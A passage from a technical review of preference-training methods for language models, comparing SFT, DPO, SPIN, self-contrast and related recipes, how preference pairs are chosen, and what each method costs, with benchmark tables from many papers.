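| SFT on dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on dialogues, then SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on dialogues, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without SFT, the model did very badly. But in the example Tunstall and colleagues print, it answers the first question correctly, in exactly the same words as the model trained with both SFT and DPO. It then keeps going, producing the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. So much of the problem was that the model hadn't learned the format of a conversation. DPO is a poor way to teach this format, which imitation teaches directly, because the DPO loss compares two answers that both follow it.

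A little imitation may be enough for that purpose. Sharma and colleagues found that Llama 7B improved quickly with the first SFT examples and then hardly at all. Training on 10% of the prompts gave nearly the same result as training on all of them, so they kept the other 90% for feedback.

The last two rows of the table compare copying the chosen answers with using DPO to train on the same answers paired with worse ones. Copying made the model worse on both tests, whereas DPO raised the MT-Bench score and barely changed the AlpacaEval score. This is another case where adding worse answers for contrast helped. However, the chosen answers came from a mixture of models, and the best of four answers to a prompt may not be very good.

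For a model that can already hold a conversation, SFT is optional, and its value depends on the answers. Shi and colleagues successfully ran DPO directly on such models, but got better results when they first used SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers. Tsai and colleagues used SFT on the older UltraFeedback answers before DNO and saw no such benefit. Llama's final length-controlled win rate was 44.9% with SFT and 45.3% without it, while Mistral 7B Instruct's was 12.6% with SFT and 18.4% without it. SFT had already lowered Mistral's score slightly before DNO began, and three rounds of DNO didn't make up the difference.

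### When experts write the answers

In nearly all these experiments, a language model judged the results. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, used human experts instead. Over about a year, seven scholars looked for questions that language models answered inadequately by the standards of Islamic ethics, theology and law. They then wrote, edited or approved better answers. This produced 2,782 answers for SFT and 5,386 preference pairs, which the researchers mixed into the much larger training data of a 4-billion-parameter model.

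Three senior scholars compared the resulting models on 150 new questions without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the model trained with the new SFT answers in 51.3% of judgments and the one trained without them in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs made much less difference. The scholars preferred the model with both kinds of data in 28.0% of judgments and the model with only the SFT answers in 20.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They called the rest ties or failures on both sides, and they rarely agreed with each other about individual questions in this comparison.

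The SFT answers had this effect even though they made up only about 0.1% of the examples in their stage of training, while the new pairs made up nearly 3% of theirs. But the pairs added little new information. Their prompts had all appeared in the SFT data, and experts had written the chosen answer in 91% of them, so most of what was new was in the rejected answers. Those came from several models, and the experts hadn't ranked a set of samples from the model in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that best-worst training would have failed here. Imitation worked well in a case that suits it, since the models' own answers were often inadequate and the experts could supply what was missing.

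### What each method costs

References can be cheap when a language model writes them. Shi and colleagues paid $40 for theirs, less than a tenth of a cent per answer. Ranking took far more computation. If a typical answer has 300 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 wrote 18 million tokens of references, while the smaller model wrote 90 million tokens of samples. For the reference-guided rankings, the smaller model then read two answers and a reference in each of 600,000 comparisons, or at least 540 million tokens. Reading tokens costs less than writing them, and a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters is cheap to run, but this is still a lot of computation for 60,000 pairs.

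Much of that computation comes from comparing every answer with every other. A reward model such as ArmoRM scores each answer once, so it would process only about 90 million tokens. Tsai and colleagues, following the original DNO design, had GPT-4o score six answers in a single request. Their procedure took about 126,000 requests, roughly half for GPT-4o to write its own answers and half for scoring. Three rounds took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 processors. About half of that time was spent on training, and the rest mostly on sampling and scoring.

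Sharma and colleagues point out that asking a commercial model to compare two answers may cost more than asking it to write a new answer, because the model has to process both.

When the work requires experts, however, reference answers take more effort to collect than preference pairs. Sencar and colleagues needed a year of scholars' time for fewer than 3,000 reference answers. The preference pairs took almost no extra work, because the scholars had already marked the models' answers as acceptable or unacceptable while looking for suitable questions.

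References also have the advantage of being reusable. Shi and colleagues trained both Llama and Qwen on the same DeepSeek-V3 answers, but they had to sample and rank new answers for each model, and do so again after SFT changed the model.

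## Do both answers in a pair have to be the model's own?

If preference pairs worked equally well whoever wrote the answers, developers could collect pairs once and reuse them, as they can with reference responses, instead of sampling and ranking new answers for every model. Several groups have tested pairs in which only one answer, or neither, comes from the model being trained.

### Pairs from weaker models

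The most surprising results come from pairs in which both answers are worse than the model's own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took the UltraFeedback pairs and removed every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs, using either SFT on the chosen answers or DPO on the pairs, and averaged their scores on eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

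| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on weaker models' answers made both Llama models worse, while DPO on the same data made them slightly better. For the larger model, DPO finished 8.4 points ahead of SFT, but 7.8 of those points came from SFT lowering the model's score. The experiment is therefore better evidence that DPO can use mediocre answers without making a model worse than that a model can learn a lot from them.

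Geng and colleagues propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, even when both are worse than its own. They tested this with bold headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averages 5.9 per answer, and they trained it on answers with other numbers of headings.

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
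| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Trained on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one, the model learned that more is better and added headings until almost every word was one. Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's target suggests why. If the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, with mean 3 in the chosen answers and mean 2 in the rejected ones, then an answer with n headings is favoured in proportion to 1.5ⁿ. A model that starts with an average of 5.9 headings then ends with an average of 5.9 × 1.5^(1/β), which is 8.9 if β is 1 and about 340 if β is 0.1. Three headings is never the target, and the pairs set no upper limit. This explanation doesn't cover SFT on answers with nine headings,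 which also overshot.

In another experiment, the chosen answers were the model's own. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts greedily, always picking the most likely next token, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same prompts. The larger model's average was 63.9 before further training. SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7, DPO that preferred its answers to the smaller model's raised it to 64.3, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

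In these pairs, almost all the information must come from the rejected answer. When a model imitates random samples of its own output, the updates that make those samples more likely cancel out on average, and imitating its greedy answers mostly just narrows the range of what it writes. The pairs can therefore teach it little except to move away from the smaller model's habits. This produced a small gain of 0.4 points, but the drop in score with reversed labels suggests that the direction of the preference was responsible.

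### Matching a recipe that used GPT-4o

Weak pairs did much better in a full-scale test. Tülu 3 is an openly documented assistant based on Llama 3. Its developers collected answers to 271,000 prompts from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced the pairs. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, an even smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones, and no judge scored them.

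| Pairs used for DPO | Average of the chosen answers' author | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | n/a | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets effectively tied with the original on this average of eleven tests, since its 0.4-point lead comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2. That test also accounts for about a third of the total improvement over the starting model.

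Some of the gain may be ordinary learning from a better model. Qwen2.5-3B is about as good as the starting model, Tülu, on average, but it scores 63.1% on MATH, where Tülu scored 31.2% before training and 42.6% after. On other tests, the trained Tülu outscored the model that wrote the chosen answers. It reached 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, twice Qwen's 17.8%. Training on the Llama pairs raised Tülu's GSM8K score from 76.0% to 81.5%, while the model that wrote the chosen answers in those pairs scores 75.7%.

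Geng and colleagues also ran SFT on answers from Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters. SFT helped only when the model that wrote the answers was stronger than the model being trained. Even SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers gained less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model. As with Direct Nash Optimization, though, the starting model had already been trained to imitate strong sources, including GPT-4o, so more imitation may have had little to add.

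Pairs from other models can also do harm. Of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, only two made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers came from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. Since even the rejected answers were much better than what Tülu usually wrote, DPO may have been teaching it to avoid good answers.

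Leaving out the judge made little difference. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. The same Qwen pairing raised the average of OLMo-2-7B, another open model, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's official preference data.

### How two bad teachers can improve a better student

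Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each input is a random d-dimensional vector, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane it falls. A vector θ* defines this plane, and each model has its own vector. A model's error rate is the angle between its vector and θ*, divided by 180 degrees, so a model that is 80% accurate is 36 degrees off.

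Two teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the labels from the better teacher, θ_c, to those from the worse one, θ_r. With all vectors scaled to length one, training moves the student on average in the direction θ_c − θ_r. However bad both teachers are, this difference points partly towards the truth, θ*, because θ_c is closer to it. The rest is noise from the teachers' mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, random mistakes are nearly perpendicular to the student's own, so a short enough step usually improves the student. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

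The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be tiny. If all three models' errors are exactly perpendicular, the best possible step takes the student from 80% to 80.2%, and a step about twice as long wipes out the gain. If the two teachers instead make the same kind of mistake, most of the noise cancels in θ_c − θ_r, and the best step takes the student to 87%.

This may be why pairs from sibling models work so well. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen probably share many tendencies and errors, and differ mainly in capability. Two samples from one model share even more. If so, a best-worst pair is useful partly because the same model wrote both answers, and that model doesn't have to be the one in training. But similarity probably helps only up to a point, since Razin and colleagues found that very similar answers cause the worst likelihood displacement.

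### A reference response over the model's own answer

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, the best-known method that trains on mixed pairs. In each round, the current model writes an answer to each prompt and is then trained to prefer the reference answer to its own. SPIN uses the DPO loss, with the model from the start of the round as the frozen copy. Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which the model learns to tell the references from its earlier version's answers, while the earlier version produces answers meant to be indistinguishable from the references.

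They started from a version of Mistral 7B trained with SFT on UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by OpenAI models, and ran SPIN on 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. The leaderboard score below is the average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Open LLM Leaderboard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 5.94 |
| Another pass of SFT on UltraChat | 57.23 | Not reported |
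| SPIN, one round | 60.80 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 62.12 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 62.97 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 63.16 | Not reported |
| DPO on UltraFeedback pairs | 61.31 | Not reported |

Training the model further to imitate these references made it worse, while training that contrasted them with its own answers kept improving it. By the second round of contrastive training, the model scored higher than one trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. More than three quarters of the leaderboard gain came from two of the six tests, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the latter of which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

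Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN stops improving exactly when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the references, and they acknowledge that this limits the method's performance. SFT has the same limit because its loss is also lowest when the distributions match, so in theory both methods have the same optimum.

A round of SPIN can overshoot, because DPO's target depends on β as well as on the references. Suppose 60% of the references are well organised, compared with 40% of the model's answers. After one fully trained round, 60% of the model's answers will be well organised if β is 1, 77% if β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% if β is 0.1. After an overshoot, the next round would lower the share, because the model's answers would be well organised more often than the references. With β below 0.5, the swings would grow from round to round if each round were fully trained. Chen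 and colleagues stopped each round after two passes through the data, used a β of 0.1 at first, and raised it to 5 for the last round.

### When mixed pairs fail

Other groups had less success with mixed pairs. In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Their starting model, the base version of Llama-3-8B after SFT on UltraChat, had a length-controlled win rate of 5.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Training it to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own raised this to 11.6%, whereas training it to imitate those answers raised it to 20.1%. Imitating them first and then training on the mixed pairs worked best, at 24.6%.

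*SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) ran one round of SPIN on similar models, using the chosen answers from UltraFeedback as references. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 barely changed. Llama's rose from 7.3% to 7.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 5.8% to 5.5%.

The difference may come from what the models had imitated beforehand. Chen and colleagues' model had already been trained on the answers that SPIN then used as references. In the two less successful cases, the model had been trained on UltraChat, and the references came from other sources, so it was unlikely to write them itself. A mixed pair then mostly contrasts two authors' styles, and the model can reduce the loss by making its own style less likely, without getting much better at writing like the reference, whereas under SFT it can reduce the loss only by making the reference more likely.

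A later paper, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), uses much the same reasoning. It trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers, first with SFT and then with DPO pairs that rank the weaker model's answers above the strong model's own. The SFT stage makes the two kinds of answer more similar, so that the DPO stage compares their quality more than their origin.

The weaker model's answers, however, are generated by comparing two versions of that model, from before and after preference training, and favouring the tokens that the training made more likely. For example, a token whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.3 beats one that stayed at 0.5. A cut-off removes tokens to which the trained version gives a very low probability. Each answer therefore reflects the contrast between a better and a worse model, and the strong model can learn from it through SFT. The paper reports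 better results on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than standard ways of training a strong model on a weak one's answers.

### Choosing which of the model's answers to reject

SPIN rejects a random sample from the model, which may be as good as the reference. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces Self-Contrast, a method meant to avoid this without a judge. Self-Contrast samples 32 or 64 answers per prompt, measures how similar in meaning each is to the reference, and rejects only answers from the less similar part of the set. It can pair one reference with up to sixteen rejected answers.

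Their experiments also come close to isolating the effect of who wrote the rejected answer. The Nectar dataset has seven ranked answers per prompt, and the top-ranked one was always the chosen answer. HH-RLHF supplies its own chosen and rejected answers. For both datasets, a Mistral 7B model was first trained to imitate the chosen answers. The last column shows win rates against those chosen answers, as judged by a reward model.

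| Rejected answer | Nectar, MT-Bench | HH-RLHF, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 6.78 | 40.0% |
| The dataset's | 7.22 | 80.7% |
| The model's own, chosen at random (SPIN) | 7.06 | 78.5% |
| The model's own, filtered | 7.28 | 82.3% |
| Eight of the model's own, filtered | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| Sixteen of the model's own, filtered | 7.41 | 85.5% |

On both datasets, a random answer from the model itself worked slightly worse as the rejected answer than a lower-ranked answer from someone else. It worked slightly better only after filtering. The differences are small, but they suggest that whether the rejected answer is worse than the chosen one matters more than whether the model wrote it. Liu and colleagues found that filtering can go too far, since the answers least like the reference tend to be irrelevant and too easy to tell apart.

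Self-Contrast makes better use of the references but doesn't replace them, so Chen and colleagues' ceiling should still apply. Yet on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored the trained model's answers above the references 85.5% of the time. The references there vary in quality and a reward model is an imperfect judge, but the result is consistent with overshooting the ceiling. The ceiling is where repeated training would eventually settle, and a single round can end up above it.

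### Letting the model rewrite its own answers

Dong et al. and Lee et al. go further and replace the reference as the chosen answer. Both train a model to improve drafts, then use the improved version as the chosen answer and an unimproved answer as the rejected one.

In their method, SynPO, Dong and colleagues train one copy of the model on their 18,000 examples to turn its own draft into GPT-4 Turbo's answer. A second copy writes 50,000 new prompts per round from random keywords. The current model answers these prompts, and the first copy rewrites the answers. The researchers use a scoring model to select the pairs in which the rewrite is much better than the starting model's answer, then train on those pairs with SimPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

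| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Best over worst of five own samples, four rounds | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| UltraFeedback's pairs | 22.0% | 21.5% |
| SynPO, four rounds | 32.1% | 34.0% |

SynPO did far better than best-worst pairs scored by the same models, but the methods differed in more than how they built pairs. SynPO's improver had learned from GPT-4 Turbo's answers, which the best-worst recipe didn't have. Just imitating those answers took Llama to a 20.1% win rate, well above what it reached after four rounds of best-worst training. SynPO's advantage over both imitation and best-worst training probably comes from applying what the improver learned from GPT-4 Turbo to many more prompts. The invented prompts themselves added little. In a single round with 20,000 prompts, they led to a win rate of 24.3%, compared with 23.8% for UltraFeedback's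 prompts.

SGPO, the method from Lee and colleagues, uses one model both to write answers and to improve them. GPT-4 Turbo first demonstrates how to revise the model's drafts, under instructions to change as little as possible and not to exceed the reference in quality. The model learns from these demonstrations, then revises its own answers to 60,800 UltraFeedback prompts with access to the reference answers. DPO then trains it to prefer each revision to the original draft.

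Lee and colleagues trained Llama with the same rejected answers and changed only the chosen ones. The length-controlled win rate was 15.0% with references as the chosen answers and 20.6% with the model's own revisions. They attribute the difference to the revisions being closer to what the model would naturally write, and the revisions were indeed more probable under the model than the references.

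However, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the revisions to the references about 70% of the time, despite the earlier instruction not to exceed the reference. The comparison therefore changes both who wrote the chosen answer and how good it is. Length may matter too, since the raw win rate rose much more, from 10.2% to 26.2%.

Both methods involve some outside teaching, although both papers describe them as self-improvement. In the SGPO experiments, a model that had learned to revise scored 15.0% with references as the chosen answers, while plain SPIN scored 7.5%. Most or all of that difference could come from the extra training on GPT-4 Turbo's text. Still, the two methods show that a reference can be more useful as a guide to revision than as a text to copy. Shi and colleagues found something similar when they gave references to the judge.

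### When a teacher grades every token

A third arrangement keeps the model's own answers but doesn't rank them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a stronger teacher model reads it, calculating how likely it would have been to write each token itself. The student's score for a token is

log [π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

The score is negative if the student gives the token a higher probability than the teacher does. Summing the scores over an answer and averaging over the student's samples gives −KL(π ‖ π_teacher), so raising this average is the same as reducing the reverse KL divergence.

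In the rug example, answer E begins "Pour boiling water". The student might give "boiling" a probability of 0.4 where the teacher gives it 0.01, for a score of −3.7. Both might then give "water" a probability of 0.9, for a score of 0. The low score goes to "boiling", the one word that makes the advice ruin the rug. A best-worst pair with E as the rejected answer doesn't show which word is wrong, and DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer, including "water".

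This combines imitation with learning from the model's own answers. The student is trained to match a teacher, but on text it wrote itself, as in the best-worst recipe. It therefore gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, which SFT on reference responses never puts it in.

This kind of distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold. A teacher that only returns text can write references or compare answers, but it can't grade tokens this way. The method also has reverse KL's weakness with tokens that the student almost never writes.

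### Own pairs against other models' pairs

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of authorship more directly by comparing DPO on UltraFeedback's ready-made pairs with DPO on pairs of the model's own answers. Arena-Hard's style-controlled score adjusts for features such as length and formatting.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, others' pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, own pairs | Qwen2.5-7B, others' pairs | Qwen2.5-7B, own pairs |
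|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 25.2 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 46.6 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 28.9 | 38.0 | 49.0 | 53.7 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 30.9 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 48.4 |
| MT-Bench | 6.94 | 7.33 | 7.83 | 7.51 |

Training on their own pairs raised the models' AlpacaEval 2 scores more, by 14.8 points for Llama and 9.8 for Qwen. On Arena-Hard, the advantage was 9.1 and 4.7 points, but adjusting for style cut it to 1.2 for each model. On MT-Bench, the two models' results went in opposite directions. Much of the gain from the models' own pairs may therefore have come from a style that judges like.

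The choice of loss can matter as much as who wrote the answers. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama with SimPO on UltraFeedback's ready-made pairs, it scored 38.2 on AlpacaEval 2, 33.0 on style-controlled Arena-Hard and 7.51 on MT-Bench, about as well as with DPO on its own pairs. For Qwen, SimPO on the ready-made pairs closed less than half of the gap to DPO on Qwen's own pairs on AlpacaEval 2, but did slightly better on both Arena-Hard scores.

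Dong and colleagues found the opposite, that UltraFeedback's pairs worked much better than best-worst pairs on AlpacaEval 2. Their starting models were very weak on that test, so the best of five samples was probably still a poor answer, while UltraFeedback's chosen answers included some from much stronger models. Yang and colleagues used more capable models, especially Qwen, and drew new samples as training went on. The difference between the two results fits the earlier evidence from Rosset and colleagues that a model's own best answers become more useful as it improves.

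In Yang and colleagues' experiments, combining ready-made pairs with pairs of the model's own answers worked better than using either kind alone. Their method, MetaAPO, uses a small additional network to estimate whether new samples would help and how much weight each pair should get, based on how well the model already handles the ready-made pair. Llama's style-controlled score on Arena-Hard rose to 40.8, compared with 32.1 for its own pairs alone, and Qwen's rose to 53.7 from 48.4. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 were smaller, at 3.2 points for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen. In the Llama run, MetaAPO generated new answers for only 58% of the prompts. Most of Llama's gain on Arena-Hard depended on the weighting, since giving the two kinds of pair equal weight brought the score back down to 33.3.

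## Is best against worst the right pair to choose?

The best-worst method trains on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. Sampling more answers widens the gap between them by an amount that is easy to estimate.

### What more samples buy

Suppose the judge's scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution. The table gives averages, in standard deviations of the score.

| Answers sampled | Best answer, above the mean | Gap between best and worst | Share of possible answers below the worst |
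|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 17% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.53 | 6% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 5.49 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 5.94 | 0.25% |

The returns from sampling more answers diminish quickly. Going from 5 answers to 16 takes about three times as much sampling and raises the best answer by about 0.6. Going from 16 to 400 takes 25 times as much and adds only another 1.2. The worst answer falls by as much as the best one rises, so an experiment that varies only the number of samples can't show whether a change in results came from the best answer or the worst.

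A wide quality gap between the two answers makes the label more reliable. If the judge's errors are as large as the real differences in quality, the judge picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time. When the pair is the best and worst of five samples, with an average gap between them, the label is right 95% of the time. With sixteen samples, this rises to 99%.

After that, there is little reliability left to gain, and the model may learn less from the pair. In the rug example, choosing A over E teaches the model not to recommend pouring boiling water on wool. If the model seldom makes that mistake but often pads its advice with the history of candles, choosing A over C would correct a more common fault. The worst of 400 answers is an extreme case. The model writes anything that bad only about once in 400 tries, so making such answers rarer barely changes what users see.

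Won and colleagues note that researchers disagree about this, with some seeking strong contrasts and others fine distinctions. They derive an ideal distribution for the rejected answers when the chosen ones are samples from the frozen copy π₀ and the developer wants to reach a target model π*:

π_l(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × [π₀(y | x) / π*(y | x)]^β

Suppose the target gives some answer a tenth as often as the frozen copy does. With β at 0.1, that answer should be only about 1.26 times as common among the rejected answers as among the frozen copy's, before rescaling. The ideal rejected answers are therefore close to a random sample of the frozen copy's answers, and very different from the worst of five. But the formula describes a fully trained model, and a short DPO run may need a stronger contrast to make progress.

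### The case for a better chosen answer

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. Their formula for DPO's target, given earlier, depends on the ratio of an answer's frequency among the chosen answers to its frequency among the rejected ones. If an answer almost never appears among the chosen ones, that ratio is near zero whether the answer makes up 20% or 40% of the rejected ones. DPO makes it rare in both cases, so making the rejected answers even worse helps little.

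They also argue that the chosen answers limit how good the model can become. If β is 1 and the rejected answers are random samples from the frozen copy, the target is exactly the distribution of the chosen answers. But they used a β of 0.1, which weakens the argument because the target can then go far beyond the chosen answers, as in the bold-headings experiment by Geng and colleagues. The formula also assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent draws, which isn't quite true of the best and worst of one set.

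Their experiments are more persuasive. They collected five answers per prompt from existing datasets and other models, ranked them with Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and varied one answer in the pair at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a Llama model that started at 12.7%.

| Chosen over rejected | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
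|---|---|---|
| Best over worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best over fourth | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best over third | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best over second | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Second over worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Third over worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Fourth over worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, using the best answer instead of the fourth-ranked one as the chosen answer added 10.7 points. Using the worst answer instead of the second-ranked one as the rejected answer added only 2.9 points, even though it changed the reward score more (by 5.3, compared with 4.0). Per point of reward score, improving the chosen answer added about five times as much as worsening the rejected one.

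Another test kept the chosen answers the same and changed only the gap in reward score between them and the rejected answers. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In a second set of pairs, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 points raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Khaki and colleagues had also found that pairing the best answer with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

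Best-worst pairs still had the highest AlpacaEval score on both sets of prompts. The evidence above suggests that they work mainly because they include the best answer.

The result may not fully apply to a model's own samples. Other models wrote most of these answers, so a higher-quality chosen answer could work much like a reference response.

Pan and colleagues also found that the source of an answer could matter more than its score. Putting the model's own answers into 10% of the UltraFeedback pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a bigger gain than any they got by lowering the rejected answer's score. They describe the new answers as rejected ones, but in their procedure a new answer becomes the chosen one if it scores higher than the original.

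### When the worst answer is too bad

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested pairs made entirely from the model's own answers, using UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the judge. They found that drawing more samples could make best-worst training less effective. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 45.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

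To find out why, they picked answers from seven points in each prompt's distribution of scores: the highest, the lowest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. This gave 21 kinds of pair, which they tried on four models with 200 samples per prompt. They then repeated part of the experiment on Llama with 400 samples per prompt.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
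|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% | n/a |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Two below | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |

When the chosen answer was the highest-scored one, results were about the same whether the rejected answer was average or two standard deviations below average. They were much worse when the rejected answer was nearly as good as the chosen one, or when it was the worst of hundreds.

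This largely reconciles the two papers. Pan and colleagues had five answers per prompt. The worst of five normally distributed scores lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, well inside the range where the choice makes little difference, so they could not have seen the harm that Xiao and colleagues found from taking the lowest of 400.

It is less clear why using the lowest-scoring answer does so much harm. If scores were normally distributed, that answer would be only about one standard deviation below the one that worked best, yet using it lowered the win rate by seven points. The very lowest scores may come from failures, such as garbled or unfinished text, that have little to do with the model's ordinary mistakes.

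Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting, and the best-worst pairs did have the lowest training loss of the six kinds they compared. Their mathematical argument, that large score gaps saturate the DPO loss, is weaker because that loss doesn't include the judge's scores.

They recommend taking the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. They use the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. It is usually closer to one standard deviation below, but judging by the table, this matters little. With this method, results generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct did slightly worse after 100.

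The improvement requires generating far more answers: 24 million for 60,000 prompts at 400 samples each, compared with 300,000 at the usual five. It may also be smaller than it looks. The SimPO paper had reported 48.2% on AlpacaEval for ordinary DPO with five samples on the same Llama model, three points more than Xiao and colleagues got from that recipe. Compared with that paper's DPO results, choosing from 400 samples adds only about one point on AlpacaEval and about two on Arena-Hard. SimPO itself scored 53.7% on AlpacaEval with five samples, so changing the loss raised that score more than changing the pair did.

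### When the rejected answer matters more

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only the source of the rejected answers, keeping the prompts, chosen answers and training the same. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first by imitating GPT-4o's programs and then with DPO. GPT-4o also wrote the chosen programs, which passed all their tests. Each rejected program failed at least one test.

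For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rejected programs came at first from the original Qwen model of the same size, and programs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama gradually replaced them. The share of test problems solved rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. At every model size, wrong programs from a smaller model worked better than the student's own.

This suggests that the choice of rejected answer matters. Every rejected program had failed, so the difference must come from how the programs failed. The result therefore doesn't show that a lower-scoring rejected answer is better.

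Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest. Another returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, so it fails only when every number is negative. The second program is nearly right, so training against it also penalises much of what the correct program does. A model that has already imitated GPT-4o makes more mistakes of this kind.

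They also gave the model rejected programs written for other prompts, and then scrambled the order of the code in them. Even the scrambled code worked better than gibberish of the same length, which gave little benefit beyond further training on the chosen programs. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the rejected answers looking like code, whatever their specific errors.

Rejected programs to which the student assigned low probability also worked better than those to which it assigned high probability. With programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score was 63.1% for the less likely programs and 61.9% for the more likely ones. The squeezing effect is worst for unlikely text, which would suggest the opposite result. In this setting, overlap with the correct answer seems to have been the bigger problem. Overlap is probably less of a problem in chat, where a bad answer is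 rarely one small edit away from a good one.

### What to do with narrow gaps

In about half of UltraFeedback's pairs, the two answers' ratings differ by less than one point. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs per run and got the best AlpacaEval 2 results from the pairs with the widest gaps. They didn't hold the quality of the chosen answer fixed, so the wide-gap pairs may have done better because their chosen answers were better, as Pan and colleagues would expect.

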